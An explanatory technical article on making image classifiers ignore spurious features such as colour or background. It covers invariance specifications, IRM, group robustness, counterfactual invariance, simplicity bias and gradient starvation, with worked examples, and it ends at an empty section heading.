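# Training image classifiers to ignore irrelevant features such as colour

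## What it means for a classifier to ignore a feature

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a label, such as "cow", "smiling" or "digit 5 to 9". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute their answers using millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure tunes these parameters on images that people have already labelled. The people who build a classifier usually have firm views about what should determine its answer. For example, they may want it to recognise a cow by the animal's outline and not by the field behind it. Ordinary training gives them no way to state this requirement. They can state it with an invariance specification, which explicitly requires that the answer not depend on a named attribute of the image, or not change under a named transformation of it. Researchers have written this requirement in several ways,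 and a classifier can meet one version while breaking another.

### Cows on grass, camels on sand

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) give the usual illustration in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. In a collection of cow and camel photographs, most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert. A network trained on the collection fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach, because it reached its low training error with a simple rule that labels green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels.

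Arjovsky and colleagues imagine photographs from two countries, with the cows on grass 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Suppose that half the animals are camels, that camels stand on sand in the same proportions, and that the two collections are equally large. A classifier that labels every animal on grass a cow and every animal on sand a camel then gets 85% of the pooled photographs right without using any features of the animal.

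Ordinary training, which researchers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools all the examples and looks for the parameters θ with the smallest average error:

θ̂ = argmin over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f_θ(xᵢ) is the classifier's answer for image xᵢ, yᵢ is the label, and the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the answer gets worse. The formula treats grass the same as horns and humps, so the classifier can use any feature that lowers the average loss. A classifier that recognised animal shapes perfectly would do better than 85%, but *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) notes that networks tend to learn simple predictive patterns first, and a green background is a very simple pattern.

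Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) report a real case like this in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. They ran pictures of cows through a commercial recognition service. For a cow on an Alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with confidence 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but no animal. The paper's main experiment is stronger evidence than these three pictures. It uses images from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by warmth or movement. Beery and colleagues trained a network on images from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on other days at those locations and on nine new locations in the same region. The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. When they cropped each image to the box around the animal, the rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error at new locations was still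 more than double. Scenery is therefore probably not the whole explanation, since lighting and camera type also change with location.

In the cow and camel example, the animal's shape is the core feature, the one relevant to the task. The landscape is a spurious attribute because it predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on what the animal is. An environment is a batch of data collected under one set of conditions, such as in one country or at one camera location. The strength of the link between landscape and label varies between environments. A group is all the examples that share one combination of label and spurious attribute, so the example has four groups: cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. The landscape rule has an average accuracy of 85% but a worst-group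 accuracy of 0%, because it misclassifies every cow on sand and every camel on grass.

### What labelled examples leave open

It would be convenient if statistics alone could pick out the spurious attributes. They can't. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, defines a spurious pair of label y and attribute value a by the condition P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y): knowledge of the attribute changes the odds of the label. Grass meets that condition. But so does the outline of a cow, and more strongly. The formula describes a correlation, and the verdict that the correlation is spurious comes from whoever chose A. (*UNMASK* also separates the correlations in the data from the smaller set that a trained model actually relies on, a distinction that matters whenever someone finds a bias in a data set and concludes that the model must share it.)

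Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, informally define a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something that "an analyst thinks shouldn't matter", so the definition relies on human judgement. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the related term "shortcut" for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) finds that the field still lacks a unified formal definition of shortcuts, and that some researchers instead mean features that break under small adversarial changes to the input. A classifier that recognises cows by their pasture background uses a shortcut in the first sense, because it fails on cows at the beach, but not in the second, because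 no small change to the pixels turns a pasture into a desert.

Testing a classifier on held-out images from the same pool as its training images also does not establish which feature it uses. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many different predictors with similar held-out performance. They retrained the same pipelines with changes as arbitrary as a new random seed. The resulting networks performed similarly on ordinary tests but differently on stress tests, which probe behaviour that ordinary tests do not cover.

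They contrast this with a structural failure, in which the spurious attribute carries information that the rest of the image lacks. Their example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show, so the best possible predictor on that data has to use the ink. Where the core feature alone determines the label, a classifier can ignore the spurious attribute without predicting any worse on data like the training data. Where the attribute adds information, as the ink does, ignoring it makes predictions worse on such data and helps only when the ink is absent.

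Pushmeet Kohli, who led research on safe and robust AI at Google's DeepMind, said in an interview that labelled examples are only a "partial specification" of the behaviour that people expect (Wiblin and Harris, 2019, *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*). They fix the answer for the images they cover and leave the rest to the training procedure. An invariance specification also covers images that nobody has collected. For example, it can require the answer to stay "cow" when the same cow appears on sand.

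### Testing, training and proving

Once written down, such a statement can serve as a specification, as in software engineering. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) uses the programmer's definition of a bug: any behaviour inconsistent with the specification. By that definition, a classifier with 99% accuracy on its test set has a bug if changing the landscape in an image changes its answer. The paper describes three ways to address such bugs.

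One way to test whether a classifier meets a specification, such as ignoring colour, is to search for the input that violates it worst. A random sample of inputs may never contain a rare failure, whereas a directed search often finds it quickly. Kohli and colleagues used such searches on reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn to act by trial and error, and found failures in minutes that would otherwise have taken days to uncover. A single violation shows that a model doesn't meet the specification, but finding none may only mean that the search was weak. Kohli and colleagues report that many image models that looked robust against weak attacks had essentially 0% accuracy against stronger ones.

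Another approach is to train for the specification directly. Interval bound propagation starts with a box in image space that contains every permitted variant of one image. At each layer of the network, it computes a new box that contains every possible output of that layer. If every point in the last box gives the correct label, the network classifies every permitted variant correctly. The computation is fast and differentiable, so training can reduce the worst-case error along with the average error.

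The last approach is to prove that a classifier is consistent with a specification for all permitted inputs. Treating verification as an optimisation problem, in which the aim is to find the largest violation, gives tighter bounds. The method is "sound but incomplete", meaning that any proof it produces is a guarantee, but the bounds may be too loose to prove a specification that does hold.

These proofs concerned small changes to pixel values, on data sets of small images. Replacing the landscape behind a cow can change many pixel values by large amounts, and nobody has an equation that describes all the images that could result. Kohli told Wiblin that "you can only verify what you can specify", and he expected specification to be harder than verification.

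### Four ways to write the requirement

The most literal version applies to each image separately. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, ask that

f(t(x)) = f(x) for every transformation t in a permitted set T.

One example is a digit classifier that should not react to the colour of the digit. This requirement can be enforced by training on the permitted variant of each image that the classifier handles worst. Doing so requires a program or generative model that can produce the changes in the set T, altering the attribute and leaving the rest of the image alone. Recolouring a digit takes a line of code, but moving a cow to the beach takes much more. Gowal and colleagues describe the ideal case as a split of the image into relevant and irrelevant factors, with P(y | relevant, irrelevant) = P(y | relevant),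 though they acknowledge that it is not always known which variations should affect the label. To test whether a classifier ignores an attribute, one can compare its answers for altered versions of the same image, which D'Amour and colleagues call a contrastive evaluation.

If nobody can alter the images, differences between data sources may do instead. Arjovsky and colleagues work with the representation Φ, the internal numerical description of an image that a network computes before its final decision layer w. They require one decision layer that is optimal in all environments at once:

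w minimises Rᵉ(w∘Φ) for every environment e,

where Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e. For the usual training losses this amounts to E[Y | Φ(X) = h] being the same in every environment: a given description of an image must mean the same thing everywhere. The landscape fails. On the assumptions above, grass means "cow" with probability 0.8 in one country and 0.9 in the other. The shape of a cow means "cow" in both. It matters that the requirement concerns probabilities. If the classifier only had to name the likelier animal, "grass, so cow" would be the best use of the landscape in both countries and would slip through.

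This version doesn't require anyone to name or annotate the landscape. It does require a record of which source each image came from, and the proportion of cows on grass must differ between sources. If it were 85% in both countries, nothing in the data would show that grass is an unreliable cue. Datasets are commonly shuffled, which destroys this record. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the makers of MNIST, the standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, shuffled together digits from different writers and so discarded the information about what is stable across writers. Invariant risk minimisation, the training method Arjovsky and colleagues propose, adds a penalty to the average loss when the shared decision layer is not optimal for every environment, or source of images.

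A cruder demand is that the classifier do well in every group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write it as a small value of

max over groups g of E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | g],

the average loss in the group with the highest loss, and they train on that maximum in place of the overall average. They need to know the group of each training image, though not of the images the classifier meets later. They also need every group to exist. *Shortcut Invariance* points to medical collections pooled from several hospitals, where each hospital's scanning protocol may go with one label so closely that no conflicting examples remain. With no cows on sand in the data, one cannot compute the accuracy on cows on sand, let alone train for it.

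High accuracy in every group also doesn't prove that a classifier ignores the feature. If a classifier correctly labels 90% of cows on grass and 90% of cows on sand, the errors may fall on different cows, so swapping the landscape could still change up to 20% of its answers. Checking accuracy group by group, which D'Amour and colleagues call a stratified evaluation, would not detect this change.

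The remaining version is statistical. It asks that the answer carry no information about the attribute A:

P(f(X) = y | A = a) = P(f(X) = y) for all y and a,

or f(X) ⟂ A for short. It needs the attribute's value for each image, and not even the labels. A variant imposes the same condition separately within each label, f(X) ⟂ A | Y, and so needs the labels too. Both come up in research on fairness, under the names demographic parity and equalised odds. The variant looks like a technicality, and the choice between the two can decide whether the classifier works at all.

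All of this concerns the network's answers. A network may accurately record the landscape in its representation without using it to classify the image. *Shortcut Invariance* aims for this kind of classifier, one that is "functionally invariant" whether or not the attribute is still present in its input.

### Counterfactual invariance and the direction of cause

Veitch and colleagues tie the literal requirement to the statistical ones. Let X(z) be the image that would have arisen had the attribute Z taken the value z and everything else stayed as it was. A classifier is counterfactually invariant if

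f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′.

This is the same condition, f(t(x)) = f(x), but a causal model of how the images are produced now defines the permitted transformations. In most applications nobody can observe X(z′), because the photographer took only one picture. But a counterfactually invariant classifier must satisfy an independence condition that can be checked in ordinary data. Veitch and colleagues prove that which condition applies depends on the causal direction between label and image.

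Suppose the label Y causes the image X, as when a person decides to write a 7 and then writes it. Veitch and colleagues call this the anti-causal direction because the classifier infers the cause from its effect. Colour Z also affects the image, and it may correlate with the label because, for example, the people who wrote the 7s mostly used a red pen. An invariant classifier f uses only the part of the image that colour does not affect. That part still correlates with colour because both correlate with the label, but the correlation disappears among images with the same label. The observable sign of invariance is therefore f(X) ⟂ Z | Y, meaning that the classifier's output is independent of colour given the label.

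Now suppose the image causes the label. Diners look at photographs of dishes, and the label records whether they order. One restaurant uses white plates and another uses dark ones. The food looks equally good at both, but the restaurant with white plates draws hungrier customers, so plate colour predicts orders. The output of a classifier that uses only the food is independent of plate colour, f(X) ⟂ Z, without conditioning on the label. Conditioning on the label would break this independence. Among the dishes that were ordered, those on dark plates probably looked better, because the customers who ordered them were less hungry, so the food's appearance correlates with plate colour.

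When the label and the attribute are correlated, a classifier generally cannot satisfy both conditions, so a practitioner who chooses a penalty assumes a causal direction, knowingly or not. Veitch and colleagues find that using the penalty for the wrong direction reduces accuracy.

Even the right kind of statistical independence between a classifier's answers and colour is necessary, but not sufficient, for the classifier to ignore colour. Suppose a classifier of red and green drawings answers "circle" for thick red outlines and thin green ones, and "square" for the rest. If half of the outlines in each combination of colour and shape are thick, its answers are independent of colour, both overall and within each label. Yet changing a drawing's colour always changes the answer. In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove that no set of independences puts any bound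 on how often the answers would stay the same if the colour were changed.

They also show that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only counterfactually invariant functions are those that use no variable affected by Z. If Z affects everything, only a constant answer qualifies. Artificial data sets contain many exceptions. For example, when a program colours a grey drawing by placing it in either the red or the green channel of an image, colour affects both channels, but their sum is exactly the grey drawing, so a function of the sum is invariant. For natural photographs, the result means that a classifier that is both exactly invariant and useful may not exist.

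### What independence costs when colour predicts the label

A small example shows how much the requirements differ. Half the drawings in a collection are circles, 90% of them red, and half are squares, 90% of them green. The label determines the drawing, and colour depends only on the label.

A classifier that reads shape perfectly and never uses colour scores 100% in all four groups, and recolouring a drawing changes none of its answers. The outline of a circle means "circle" in any environment, however the colours are distributed. But the classifier's answers match the colour of the drawing 90% of the time because the correct answers do, so it badly fails the standard f(X) ⟂ A.

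What would it take to pass? Let q be the share of red drawings that a classifier calls "circle". Independence forces the same share q among green drawings. Of the red drawings 90% are circles, so the classifier gets at least |0.9 − q| of them wrong. Of the green drawings 10% are circles, so it gets at least |q − 0.1| of those wrong. Red and green drawings are equally common, which gives

error ≥ ½(|0.9 − q| + |q − 0.1|) ≥ ½ × 0.8 = 0.4.

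The classifier's accuracy cannot exceed 60%, however well it recognises shapes, but it can reach 60% with any q from 0.1 to 0.9. At q = 0.5, it has to call 40 of every 90 red circles "square" and 40 of every 90 green squares "circle".

| Classifier | Accuracy | Answers that match the colour | Worst-group accuracy | Answers that flip on recolouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses shape only | 100% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
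| Uses colour only | 90% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Always answers "circle" | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Best with answers independent of colour (q = 0.5) | 60% | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The constant classifier passes two of the tests but is useless, which is why every method in this field requires accuracy as well as invariance. The classifier in the bottom row makes its answers independent of colour by treating red circles differently from green circles, so it has to use colour. A classifier blind to colour can make its answers independent of colour only by making them independent of shape too. If it calls a share a of circles and a share b of squares "circle", its rate of "circle" answers is 0.9a + 0.1b on red drawings and 0.1a + 0.9b on green ones. These rates are equal only when a = b, and its accuracy is then 50%. A strong enough penalty on the overall dependence between answer and colour thus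 rewards a network for using colour, which the penalty was supposed to prevent.

The conditional version, f(X) ⟂ A | Y, avoids this problem. Once the label is fixed, the shape reader's answer is fixed too, so it cannot vary with colour. The causal analysis gives the same condition for this collection, where the label comes before the drawing. The unconditional version lowers the maximum accuracy further as the correlation grows. If colour matches the label in a share p of cases, with p at least one half, the same derivation limits accuracy to 1.5 − p. At 99% agreement, which a careless collection can easily reach, the limit is 51%.

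## Colour against shape when both predict the label equally well

Suppose a training set contains red circles labelled 1, green squares labelled 2 and blue triangles labelled 3. Colour and shape each predict the label perfectly. The training set covers only three of the nine possible combinations of colour and shape, which leaves 3⁶ = 729 ways to label the other six, all with zero training error. A network that uses colour labels a red triangle 1, while one that uses shape labels it 3, and both have the same average training loss. The examples give no statistical reason to prefer either network, so the outcome depends on the architecture and the training procedure.

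One might expect networks to split evenly between the two rules, or to blend them. In controlled experiments they mostly end up using colour.

### Cues in open competition

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated 100,000 images that combine ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. From these they drew training sets in which two of the features always went together and both predicted the label, while the third varied freely. They trained two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, then froze them and trained a linear layer to decode each feature from the network's internal activations. When colour and shape both predicted the label, the linear layer decoded colour almost perfectly and shape much less accurately. When shape and texture both predicted it, shape was easier to decode. Training on matched colours and shapes even made shape harder to decode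 from some layers of AlexNet than it had been with random weights, although shape predicted every label.

The order of colour, then shape, then texture already existed before training. The linear layer could decode colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. Part of the preference therefore seems to come from the architecture. However, this method only measures what a representation contains, so it doesn't show how the network would label a red triangle.

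Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, tested which cues networks use when several predict the label equally well. They added four colours to a set of simple shapes on a black background. In the training images, colour, shape, scale and orientation all agreed with one of three labels. They then tested the networks on every combination of cues and scored the answers once for each cue, as if that cue defined the correct label. A network that uses only colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for every other cue, because each of the others agrees with colour in a third of the combinations.

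A plain feed-forward network and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, had almost exactly these scores. ResNet20, a convolutional network with 20 layers, also scored near 100% for colour but showed some sensitivity to scale, shape and orientation, in that order. Ten runs with different random starting weights gave similar results. When Scimeca and colleagues removed colour from the competing cues, scale took its place.

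In a repeat of the test on face photographs, ethnicity, gender and age predicted the label equally well. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. None of the three cues fully accounted for the networks' accuracy, so the networks probably also used an unannotated cue.

The pattern extends beyond colour. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) joined MNIST digits to small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of images in ten classes. One class paired the digit zero with cars, and the other paired the digit one with trucks. They trained four well-known convolutional networks on 50,000 of these images, then replaced either the digit or the photograph in each test image with one from a randomly chosen image. The networks did no better than chance when the digits were replaced, but replacing the photographs did not noticeably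 change their answers or output scores.

GoogLeNet, one of the four networks, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone, so the photographs were not too hard to learn. The digits allow 100% accuracy, which makes some preference for them reasonable, but a gap of 4.6 percentage points doesn't explain why the photographs had no influence at all.

All these experiments except the one with faces use artificial images. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, explain that researchers use such data because the field lacks a general, rigorous definition of a feature, and the features of artificial images are easier to specify. The colours in these experiments are also few and easy to tell apart, so the results don't establish that colour beats shape for all kinds of colours and shapes.

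### Simple rules and abundant solutions

Shah and colleagues attribute their results to simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. They define the simplicity of a cue as the smallest number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that cue allows. If all examples of one class lie to the left of a point and all those of the other lie to the right, one piece is enough. If the classes alternate in five bands along a line, the boundary needs four pieces.

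A network with 2,000 hidden units, trained on data with one single-threshold cue and 249 five-band cues, used only the single-threshold cue, although each cue was enough to predict the label perfectly. Networks trained without the single-threshold cue learned the bands and reached 100% accuracy, so the first network's failure to learn them was not due to a shortage of examples or a lack of capacity.

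They also prove a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer, trained on data with one single-threshold cue, one three-band cue and many noise coordinates. Training makes the weights on the single-threshold cue roughly √d times as large as those on the three-band cue, where d is the total number of coordinates. This happens even when the two classes lie much closer together along the single-threshold cue. Relying on that cue then makes the classifier easier to fool with small changes to the input.

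Scimeca and colleagues offer a related explanation based on counting solutions. Many settings of a network's parameters fit the training data. If far more of them correspond to colour rules than to shape rules, training will usually arrive at a colour rule. Earlier theoretical work suggests such an imbalance. When parameters are drawn at random, the probability of obtaining a function f is at most about 2^(−aK(f)+b), where K(f) is the complexity of f, measured as the length of the shortest program that computes it, and a and b are constants. Each extra unit of complexity therefore lowers the bound by a constant factor.

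Nobody can compute K(f) exactly, so the study estimated it by shrinking a ResNet20 to find the smallest version that could still learn a cue's labels with under 1% training error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. For orientation, even 273,000 were not enough. This ranking matches the order in which ResNet20 had used the cues.

They also took networks that already used a particular cue, randomly changed the weights, and trained them again. Networks that used colour still used colour after large changes, whereas networks that used shape, scale or orientation gradually moved towards colour. But shape was more stable than scale by this measure, even though the networks had preferred scale and scale had needed fewer parameters. The number of nearby solutions is therefore only a rough guide to which cue a network will use.

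### How an early cue starves the others

Another explanation is the order in which a network learns features. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed this idea into a general explanation of why networks miss predictive features.

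A network learns more slowly as its errors shrink. With two classes, the usual loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the network's score for the correct label. The slope of this loss has size 1/(1 + e^m), which is also the probability the network gives to the wrong label. Every weight update is proportional to this number. It is close to zero once the network is confident and correct, so learning slows for all cues, including those the network has barely begun to learn.

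A small example shows the effect. A classifier has one weight u for colour and one weight v for shape, both starting at zero. Each image carries a colour signal of strength 3 and a shape signal of strength 1, and both always point to the correct label, so m = 3u + v. With very small training steps, u grows at the rate 3/(1 + e^m) and v at the rate 1/(1 + e^m). The score m therefore grows at the rate 10/(1 + e^m), which gives

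m + e^m = 1 + 10t

after training time t. Shape always supplies a tenth of the score. If the images had no colour, the equation would be m + e^m = 1 + t, and shape would supply the whole score.

| Training time t | Probability still on the wrong label | Score from colour | Score from shape | Score from shape if there were no colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.96 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1% | 4.11 | 0.46 | 2.18 |
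| 100 | 0.1% | 6.21 | 0.69 | 4.57 |

At time 100, shape contributes 0.69 to the score, compared with 4.57 if there had been no colour to learn. On a new image whose colour and shape disagree, the classifier assigns a probability of only 0.4% to the label indicated by shape. Training for ten times as long would raise shape's contribution to 0.92.

Pezeshki and colleagues prove a similar result for very wide networks, whose output is approximately a linear function of their parameters. When two features occur in the same examples, strengthening the dominant one reduces the trained network's response to the other. They also demonstrate the effect by training a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points on a plane. When the classes overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network used both axes. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could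 separate the classes, it used only the horizontal axis. Longer training, a different optimiser and several common forms of regularisation, which discourage a network from fitting its data too closely, did not change this.

One remedy, spectral decoupling, adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖ŷ‖² to the loss, where ŷ is the list of the network's scores on the training examples and λ sets the penalty's strength. This keeps the network from becoming so confident in one cue that it stops learning the others. Its developers trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs in which blond hair is much more common among women. After they tuned four settings for the task, the penalty raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 40.35% to 83.24%.

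CelebA contains some blond men, so hair colour and gender sometimes disagree. In the small example above, colour and shape appear in the same proportion in every image, so the penalty would limit the total score but colour would still supply nine tenths of it. The penalty also does not make a network ignore colour. When Pezeshki and colleagues tested it on coloured digits, the network learned both colour and shape.

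### Predictive cues and available cues

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties of a cue that earlier work often mixed together. Predictivity is the probability that the cue indicates the correct label, and availability is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input. They argue that the "strength" of a feature in Pezeshki and colleagues' theory confounds the two.

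In one study, researchers generated inputs from two hidden cues and controlled how often each matched the label, independently of how available it was. They made a cue more available by amplifying its signal, or less available by passing it through layers of a random network that a classifier would have to undo. They then compared each trained network's reliance on the cues with that of the statistically optimal classifier, because even an optimal classifier makes some use of the weaker cue.

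When both cues were correct 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied more on a cue that was correct only 85% of the time than on one correct 90% of the time. In a simplified mathematical model of a two-layer network, the cue with the larger product aμ dominates, where a is the cue's amplification and μ increases with its predictivity. For cues correct 85% and 90% of the time, the less predictive cue dominates once it is amplified about 1.24 times as much as the other. The model relies on several approximations, so the exact threshold means little for real networks.

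The size of an object has a similar effect. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square in each image and used their colours as the two cues. A ResNet18 relied too much on the circle's colour when the circle was larger, even if the square's colour was the better predictor. This may help explain why networks use backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the object does. In photographs of birds on land and water, making the background smaller or removing its colour improved accuracy on birds whose background suggested the wrong label.

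In *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*, Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023) kept the correlation between colour and label fixed and changed only the size of a coloured patch behind MNIST digits. They sorted the digits into five classes, and in each class 99.5% of the images had the same background colour. After ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was 0% with large patches, 66% with medium ones and 97% with small ones. The effect of colour on the classifier therefore ranged from decisive with large patches to almost none with small ones.

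### Where the explanations disagree

These explanations overlap but sometimes make different predictions. If simplicity depends only on the number of straight pieces in a boundary, a network should have no preference between two cues that each need one piece. But Hermann and colleagues tested such pairs and found that amplifying one cue was enough to make networks prefer it. Signal size alone doesn't explain the evidence either, because in Shah and colleagues' proof the network relies on the single-threshold cue even when that cue separates the classes by a smaller distance.

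Availability can cover both results, because it includes the size of a signal and the difficulty of extracting it. But the concept can become circular if researchers call a cue available simply because networks use it. Hermann and Lampinen avoid this by measuring how readable a cue is in untrained networks. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that its measure of availability rises with the correlation between cue and label, so availability and predictivity are not fully separate in practice. This measure can also miss a shortcut that the network learns after another one.

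Under gradient starvation, a network should learn the harder cue if the easier one leaves enough errors to correct. Hermann and Lampinen found some support for this in a non-visual task where the harder cue was correct 90% of the time. When the easy cue was correct only 65% of the time, the network learned it first but later relied more on the harder one. When the easy cue was correct 80% of the time, the network still relied more on it at the end of training.

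Shah and colleagues made the simple cue correct 95% of the time and gave the networks several complex cues that were always correct. The networks still used only the simple cue and reached about 95% accuracy on new data. Their accuracy on the training data was between 98% and nearly 100%, so they had probably memorised many of the examples where the simple cue was wrong. Memorising these examples removes the training errors that would otherwise push the networks to learn the complex cues.

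The small linear example above strongly favours colour, whereas Hermann and colleagues found little bias in linear networks, because the data differed. Their cues were sometimes wrong, so the loss had a single best solution, which a linear classifier could reach by adjusting its weights to compensate for the size of each signal. When both cues are always right, as in the example above, the loss can keep falling indefinitely and the path of training determines how much weight each cue receives, so even a very simple model can develop a strong preference.

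### Larger and pretrained networks

Extra capacity didn't lead larger networks to learn both cues in these experiments. Hermann and colleagues found that bias increased with depth. Shah and colleagues saw the same exclusive reliance on digits in networks with up to 121 layers (DenseNet121). They also tried combining the answers of several independently trained networks and, separately, training on inputs altered to cause errors, but neither made the networks use the complex cues. All these networks are small by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about much larger models trained on web data.

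Pretraining on a large set of photographs can substantially raise worst-group accuracy. Joshi and colleagues trained networks to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds in images where the background usually matched the type of bird. With ordinary training, a network pretrained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, reached a worst-group accuracy of 65.7%, compared with 12.8% for one that started from random weights.

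Pretraining may not have reduced the network's reliance on backgrounds. A network trained from random weights reached a worst-group accuracy of only about 51%, close to chance, even with equal numbers of images from every group, apparently because there were too few images to learn the difference between the birds from scratch. A pretrained network already has features that describe animals, which makes the birds themselves an easier cue to extract. Hermann and colleagues found that changing the size and colour of backgrounds still affected pretrained networks, so pretraining had not removed their sensitivity to how easy a cue is to extract.

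### Why more of the same data does not help

Enlarging the training set, which usually helps rule out wrong rules, doesn't help when colour and shape predict the label equally well in every new image. A million more red circles, green squares and blue triangles would still fit both rules perfectly, and would not make shape easier to extract. Pezeshki and colleagues describe a similar problem with a chess book that marks every best move with a red arrow. A network could learn to play chess or to follow the arrows, and more books marked the same way would not distinguish between the two.

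Training images that contradict the colour rule can separate colour from shape, as Ahmed, Bengio and colleagues (2021) showed in *Systematic generalisation with group invariant predictions*. They gave each MNIST digit its own typical colour in 80% of the training images and compared two ways of colouring the other 20%. In one training set, these exceptions had colours that were not typical of any digit, so a typical colour never pointed to the wrong digit. Accuracy was 38.7% on test images that showed digits in the typical colours of other digits. In the other training set, the exceptions had the typical colours of other digits, and accuracy on the same test was 97.6%.

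When no images show the missing combinations of colour and shape, an invariance specification can supply their labels. In the example of three colours and three shapes, requiring that recolouring an object leave its label unchanged determines the labels of all six missing combinations. A red triangle, for instance, must have label 3 because a blue triangle does. Training on recoloured copies of the images then makes the colour rule produce errors, so colour no longer lowers the loss. Requiring instead that changing the shape leave the label unchanged would label the same six combinations by colour and fit the original images equally well.

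## Red and green digits: invariance learned from two environments

Recolouring the training images works only for someone who already knows that colour is irrelevant and can change it. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs only environments that differ in how reliably colour predicts the label. Arjovsky and colleagues tested it on Coloured MNIST, an artificial data set designed to make ordinary training fail. Much of the later argument about IRM concerns this data set or a simplified version of it.

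### Building Coloured MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues turned each grey MNIST digit into a red or green one with one of two labels, as follows:

1. Give the digits 0 to 4 the provisional label 0, and the digits 5 to 9 the provisional label 1.
2. Flip the provisional label with a probability of 25%. The result is the final label, which the classifier has to predict.
3. Colour the digit red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, then swap the colour with probability p.

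The swap probability p is 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment. Colour therefore agrees with the final label 80% of the time in the first (the 80% environment) and 90% of the time in the second (the 90% environment). It agrees only 10% of the time in the test environment, so a classifier that relies on colour does much worse than chance there. The digit's shape agrees with the final label 75% of the time in all three environments.

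The test depends on the label flips. Without them, a network that read every digit correctly would make no errors, and colour could not improve its predictions. The flips make even such a network wrong a quarter of the time. Colour depends on the label after the flip, so, like the surgical ink around skin lesions, it carries information about the label that the core feature lacks.

### Why ordinary training follows colour

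Ordinary training (ERM) pools the two training environments. If they are equally large, colour agrees with the label in 85% of the pooled images and shape in 75%. The two cues point to different labels in about a third of the images, and in those images the probability that colour is right is

(0.85 × 0.25) / (0.85 × 0.25 + 0.15 × 0.75) ≈ 0.65.

The best rule on the pooled data therefore follows colour whenever colour and shape conflict. The rest of the time the two give the same answer, so the rule amounts to reading colour alone. It is right 85% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test environment, where shape would have been right in 96% of the conflicts.

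This failure differs from the preference for easy cues. A learner with unlimited data and no bias towards simple rules would still follow colour here, because colour is the better predictor in both training environments.

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks with each method ten times. The table compares their average results with two calculated limits.

| Classifier | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
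|---|---|---|
| Always follows colour (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Reads every digit correctly and ignores colour (calculated) | 75% | 75% |

The ERM network scored above 85% in training. No rule based on colour and shape can do that on fresh images, so the network had probably memorised some of the training images. Its 17.1% test accuracy shows that it sometimes followed shape. Because the greyscale network can't use colour, its accuracy is 0.75a + 0.25(1 − a), where a is the share of digits it assigns to the correct half. Its accuracy of 73.0% therefore means that it assigned 96% of the digits to the correct half.

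IRM came within about six percentage points of the greyscale network's accuracy without being told which feature to ignore. It didn't remove the influence of colour completely, because a classifier that ignored colour would be about equally accurate in every environment, and the IRM network's accuracy fell four points in the test. Arjovsky and colleagues also found that the network's very high and very low scores still meant slightly different things in different environments. They suspect that too few images had such scores for training to correct this.

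### From the principle to a usable penalty

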